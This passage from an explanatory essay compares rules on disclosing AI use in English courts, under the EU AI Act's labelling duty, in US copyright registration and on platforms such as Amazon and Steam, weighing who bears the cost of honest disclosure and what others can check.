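| Expert report | Expert needs the court's permission to draft with generative AI | Expert explains any AI that generated or influenced the substance |

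The rules differ most on experts. Asking for permission lets a judge decide what is acceptable before the expert does the work, so an expert who gets permission has little to fear from disclosure. But asking takes up the court's time, and an expert who expects a refusal has a reason not to ask. The English approach is quicker, but experts learn what the judge thinks of their methods only after they have used them.

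New South Wales asks lawyers who used AI in written argument to vouch for their citations. A brief written without AI can also contain a false citation, so it would be simpler to ask every lawyer for the same assurance. That would also avoid singling out those who used AI.

### Whose mind, or whether it is right

One principle explains most of these distinctions. Rules should require disclosure of AI use when a document's value depends on whose thinking it contains, and verification when its value depends on being correct. The quality of a legal argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the judge can read the cases it cites. A witness's account is useful only if it comes from the witness. The value of an expert's report depends on both authorship and correctness, since the court can check the calculations but also relies on the expert's independent opinion.

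*R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, involved a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe how a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible, one that would put the offence in a higher sentencing category. The statement drew on what the victim had said in the interview. But verifying its facts could not have solved the problem, because even if they were all correct, the judge would have been wrong to take its emotional force as the victim's own.

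Another Court of Appeal case shows that a declaration on a document can miss AI's influence. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that a complainant in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination and had practice questions with suggested answers on their phone. The trial judge treated this as improper coaching and stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The complainant had recorded their main evidence long before using AI, and the jury could see the practice material and judge the later answers in light of it. Ordinary coaching happens in private and leaves a jury much less to examine.

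Such a witness could still be worse off for being honest. Lady Justice King warned that a complainant who uses AI may face a wider and more intrusive investigation of their online activity, and the law firm Reed Smith also emphasises this risk. People who expect investigators to search their private messages have a strong reason not to disclose that they used a chatbot, regardless of how the jury would view it.

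The principle needs an addition for work that readers can't check. Lawyers increasingly use AI to search large collections of documents for those that matter to a case. Birss, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, sees no need to explain a search that turned up a useful document, because anyone can read the document. But if a party claims that its search found every important document in the collection, it should disclose the search method, because the opponent can't test that claim by reading what the search found. Scientific journals require a methods section for much the same reason.

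Translations are an easier case for disclosure rules. The interim report suggested allowing machine translation of witness statements if the party names the tool, because the other side has the original and can check the translation against it. Naming the tool is useful here, but a judge would learn almost nothing from it in a skeleton argument.

### People without lawyers

The reasons for exempting lawyers don't apply to litigants in person, people who conduct their own cases. No regulator can discipline them, and judges can't assume they know the law. They also rely on AI more, because it may be the only advice they can afford. According to the EWI, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then England's most senior civil judge, told expert witnesses that almost every prospective litigant was consulting AI before seeing a lawyer.

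The working group's remit did not cover litigants in person, but its interim report discussed requiring them to declare AI use. A declaration could warn the judge that a document might contain invented law. But people might ignore the requirement, and the group did not want to discourage them from using a tool that helps people use the courts. The final report recommended that the CJC and the rule committee consider guidance "as a matter of urgency".

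Requiring a declaration would be harder on litigants in person than on lawyers. Many would not know about the requirement, and few could confirm that a chatbot's account of the law was right. Those who declared AI use honestly might then face more suspicion than those who didn't. The commentator Ma argues in New Law Journal that courts already penalize many litigants in person for honest use, though this is one person's opinion, not a count of cases. The existing English guidance is gentler. A judge who thinks a litigant has used a chatbot can ask what checks they made and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit.

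Birss, who is due to succeed Vos, has suggested a remedy that requires no disclosure. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that he favours a strict page limit on the outline of a case, to help judges cope with claims drafted by AI. A limit would treat honest and dishonest users alike and, unlike a declaration, would address the length of these documents. It wouldn't make the contents accurate, and it could hurt someone who used no AI but struggles to write briefly. Chatbots are rather good at shortening drafts, so the limit may lead more people to use them.

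Evidence is the most difficult part, because a litigant in person is often also the main witness. They may sensibly ask a chatbot to organise their legal claim, but then have to write their witness statement without it. Lawyers know why the two documents are treated differently, but most other people won't unless the guidance explains it.

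## Disclosure rules in legislation, copyright and commercial platforms

If the English proposals take effect, lawyers will be able to use AI in their written arguments without declaring it, because a named person is responsible for each document. The European Union already applies a similar idea to published text. Article 50 of its AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

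### Published text under the EU AI Act

The duty falls on deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, who must also label deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, but not those who regularly earn money from what they publish. If a newspaper's staff use AI, the newspaper is the deployer, not the individual journalist.

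In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on which texts need a label. A text needs one only if it is open to a fairly large audience, is meant to inform that audience, and concerns something that matters to society at large. An AI-generated summary of a news article about a town council's decision meets all three conditions, and so does an AI-altered article about diets and disease. A fantasy novel written by AI and a consultant's advice to a client do not.

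Under the guidelines, the exception applies only if reviewers know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or asking a second AI system to do the review is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility should also publish contact details.

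The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. AI companies with older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but publishers got no such delay. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (PPC Land, 2026). National authorities will do most of the enforcement. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's office, which began work on 28 October, as the first of these authorities to be fully set up. Many countries may therefore have nobody yet to check whether publishers comply.

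In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that gives publishers a recognised way to show that they comply. Labels on text should appear at the top, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning, and can cover only the part that AI produced. Publishers can use a free icon that reads "AI generated" or "AI modified". The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the part of the code on labelling, including the news sites 15min and Delfi.

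### Whether the exception rewards real review

A publisher that uses AI and checks the result carefully doesn't have to label it, so it avoids the disclosure penalty without deceiving anyone about what the law requires. Few other disclosure rules let honest AI users avoid the penalty by doing something useful. The exception also suits how readers interpret labels. Altay and Gilardi found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that nobody had supervised the AI, and that interpretation will usually be correct if publishers label text only when the law requires it.

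The weakness is the evidence publishers must keep. Under the code, signatories that aren't already subject to media standards must have a written policy that names the person or organisation responsible and describes the review staff and procedures, but they needn't "document individual instances" of review. News organisations can rely on their existing procedures. A publisher that skips both the review and the label can therefore produce the same policy as one that reads every word.

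The description of staffing may still help an authority catch the worst cases. If a site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one editor working eight hours, the editor has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little time to check the facts of a news article. To catch a site that publishes five articles a day and reviews only three, an authority would need other evidence, such as invented quotations or a complaint from an employee.

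The machine-readable marks that AI companies add can show that AI produced a text, but not whether a person reviewed it. A short record of who checked each article, when, and what they changed would be better evidence of review. Keeping the record would take time, and a dishonest publisher could fill it in without doing the work, though creating a false record is riskier than keeping none.

The guidelines count academic peer review as human review, so a journal article drafted by AI would presumably need no label under the Act once it had passed peer review and the journal had taken responsibility for it. This exemption is generous to journals, since reviewers rarely check every fact. At SODA, for example, experts gave good scores to a paper whose later proofs had no substance.

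The rules are less clear for self-published authors. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. An individual can hold editorial responsibility, but the guidelines don't say whether a climate scientist could review their own AI-generated book. If self-review counts, most people who use AI carefully for their own work will have nothing to disclose. If it doesn't, a freelance expert must label work that a newspaper could publish unlabelled after an editor checked it.

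So the exception rewards publishers who take the law seriously for reviewing what they publish, but on present evidence it does little to stop others from claiming it falsely. It also leaves readers unable to tell whether an unlabelled article was written entirely by people or entirely by AI.

### What honesty costs in US copyright

American copyright protects only what a person created, so the US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a minimal amount and exclude it from their claim. They must also provide "a brief explanation of the human author's contributions", according to the Office's guidance as quoted in an article on Mondaq. Applicants who registered AI-generated material earlier should correct the record.

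This legal disadvantage of honesty differs from the disclosure penalty found in experiments. Suppose a novelist writes ten chapters and a model writes two. The novelist disclaims the two chapters and registers the other ten. Anyone may copy the disclaimed chapters, but copyright would not have protected them even if the novelist had not disclosed the model's role. By disclosing it, the novelist loses only the appearance of owning those two chapters, and copyright in the other ten is unaffected. In the creative-writing experiments, by contrast, readers marked down a whole story even if AI had only assisted its author.

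A certificate that seems to cover the whole book is still valuable, because it may deter people from copying any of it and may impress a film company that wants to buy the rights. The Office would struggle to check how each work was made, because it receives roughly half a million applications a year (March 2023 policy statement, quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*).

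Detection becomes much more likely if the owner sues someone for copying, because the defendant has a reason to look for flaws in the registration and can demand drafts and chat logs through the court. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411*, if the defendant alleges that the applicant knowingly gave false information, the court must ask the head of the Office whether it would have refused registration had it known the truth. Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, warn that the Office can also cancel the registration. The novelist could then lose the registration for the ten human-written chapters as well.

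An innocent mistake doesn't carry the same risk. The Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that an applicant who misunderstood the law had not knowingly given false information. This protects honest applicants who are confused about the threshold, but dishonest applicants can also claim they were confused.

Detection is therefore most likely for works valuable enough to litigate over. An author whose book never leads to a lawsuit will probably never be asked about AI, but a studio that expects to defend its copyright has good reason to tell the truth.

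Publicity can expose AI use too. According to The Fashion Law, the Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in full before media attention revealed that its images came from the image generator Midjourney. The Office then issued a narrower registration covering the text and the arrangement of the images. The comic's author got roughly what an honest application would have earned, so exposure brought little extra punishment in this case.

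The rule is harder on people who sincerely believe they authored what the AI produced. Jason Allen used as many as 600 prompts to make an image in Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not disclaim the AI-generated part, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"*. In a court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) said that he could probably have registered the work if he had disclaimed that part. Allen had to give up a claim he thought was right or go without registration, and he sued the Office. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes a similar lawsuit by another applicant, Sahni, filed in May 2026. Until courts settle how much control makes a person the author, honest applicants can disagree about what they have to disclaim.

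Few copyright registrations disclose AI-generated material. Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the U.S. Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims that disclaimed AI-generated material. The Office reported 415,780 registrations in the 2025 financial year alone (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). If it registered works at a similar rate from March 2023, when it issued its guidance, about 0.5% of registrations included such a disclaimer.

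That figure doesn't measure how many applicants broke the rule, because many registered works contain no AI-generated material, and an author who used AI only as an aid may have nothing to disclaim. But it is low for a period when AI-generated text and images became common, and the Office has no independent count to compare it with.

### Private answers at Amazon, public ones on Steam

Amazon's rule for self-published books, introduced in September 2023, distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content. Authors had to tell the company about text, images or translations that AI had created, even if they had edited the result heavily. They didn't have to report using AI to edit or improve their own work, or to brainstorm ideas. Amazon asked authors about AI-generated content when they uploaded a book and didn't show their answers to shoppers.

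In January 2024, Steam, a large online shop for computer games, began requiring developers to describe the AI-generated content in their games. It displayed a description on the game's store page, where players could see it before buying. In January 2026 Steam's owner, Valve, reworded the disclosure form to focus on content that players see or hear, rather than on tools that make development more efficient.

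Amazon's threshold for disclosure depended on who produced the first version, so a novelist who rewrote every sentence of an AI draft still had to report it. Steam's revised form depended on what reached the audience. A studio might have nothing to report if it used AI only to organise its work, but it would have to disclose an AI-made poster on a wall in the game.

Private disclosure protects honest authors from readers' prejudice but not from the platform, which might use their answers to decide which books to recommend. Authors who don't know how the platform will use their answers have a reason not to disclose. Public disclosure exposes honest developers to prejudice from any potential buyer, but it also lets players who object to AI avoid games that use it and lets others judge the developer's explanation.

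The best evidence on disclosure by book authors is discouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran a detector on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial AI text were selling in commercial quantities and taking top positions from books without it, and none carried an AI disclosure for readers. Some of the writers may have told Amazon privately, but nobody outside the company can measure that. This is a serious weakness of private disclosure if the public is supposed to trust the rule.

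Without labels, some readers try to judge for themselves whether AI wrote a book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that 4.4% of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers suggested AI had written the book. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the latter had only 37 critical reviews. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, so a shopper who looked only at the rating wouldn't have known about the suspicion. An author who used no AI can't answer such suspicions with a disclosure form that readers can't see.

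Other platforms combine creators' statements with detection. According to Wu and colleagues, YouTube and Meta can remove undisclosed AI content or make it less visible, while X, Reddit and Bluesky did not require disclosure. EU law does little to make shops responsible for labelling. The law firm William Fry explains that a company is not a deployer if it only distributes other people's AI content. The duty to label an unreviewed AI guide to climate change therefore falls on its author, who would not meet it by disclosing the AI use privately to Amazon.

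### What people infer from a missing label

Public labels can mislead people about content that has no label. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, participants found the unmarked false headlines more believable than they did when no headlines had warnings. Participants may have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, presumably because an unmarked headline might now not have been checked.

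Not every experiment finds this effect. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sietsema and colleagues of labels modelled on nutritional information, in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Those labels described how trustworthy a news item was, so readers may not have taken a missing label to mean that the item had passed a check. Most of this research also concerns whether a claim is true, not who wrote it. The image experiment reported in *Unspectacular Feed*, which is the closest evidence on AI, did find a similar effect.

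The EU's exception for AI text that an editor has reviewed makes it easy to mistake a missing label for a sign of human writing. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 100 news articles. Editors properly review 40 of the 50, and publishers label five of the other ten, which leaves 95 articles unlabelled. A reader who assumes that people wrote all 95 will be wrong about 45 of them, almost half, while a reader who assumes that a person either wrote or reviewed each one will be wrong about only five. The label would mislead fewer people if it said "not reviewed by a person", because AI-written articles need it only when no one has properly reviewed them.

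### Certificates for human-made work

A certificate lets people who used no AI say so, instead of requiring disclosure from those who used it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched one called Human Authored in January 2025. Authors who state that a person wrote their book can display a trademarked logo, and minor uses of AI such as spelling checks are allowed. The scheme relied on authors' word, though the Guild could act against misuse of its trademark.

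A certificate of this kind is a declaration that AI contributed nothing, with a legal agreement attached. The Guild can confirm who signed it, and people probably find it harder to lie in a signed contract than to say nothing. But no certifier can confirm that the declaration is true, even by asking for drafts and edit histories.

Certificates can also harm honest authors who don't apply. Suppose 40 of 100 authors used AI, and 20 of the 60 who didn't use it get a certificate. Half of the 80 authors without one used AI, compared with 40% of all authors, so a logical reader becomes more suspicious of everyone without a certificate, including the 40 who used no AI but never applied. If ten of the AI users then obtain certificates dishonestly, a third of all certificates are false.

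It is unclear whether a certificate benefits its holder. In the experiment Carnevale described, an employee who avoided AI on principle had no better reputation than one who said nothing about it. A certificate may help more on Amazon, where some shoppers already suspect AI use, but a larger benefit would also attract more false applications.

The table compares the approaches by who bears the cost of honesty and what anyone can check.

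| Approach | Who bears the cost of honesty | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU label with a review exception | Publishers who admit that nobody reviewed the text | Staffing, contact details and factual errors, but seldom the review itself |
| Copyright disclaimer | Applicants, who give up any claim to the AI-generated parts | Little at registration; drafts and logs in a lawsuit |
| Private answer to a platform | Authors, if the platform uses the answer against them | The platform can run a detector or ask for drafts; readers can check nothing |
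| Public label | Creators who disclose, with every potential buyer | Buyers can report AI content that they notice and the label omits |
| Human-made certificate | People who used no AI, including those who never apply | The signature, and drafts if the certifier asks for them |

Amazon keeps authors' answers about AI use private, so buyers can't penalize authors for disclosing it, but they also can't help check the answers. A player who spots a six-fingered character in a video game can compare it with the developer's public statement about AI use and complain if the two conflict. A reader who finds a chatbot's reply left in a novel can't tell whether the author told Amazon about using AI.
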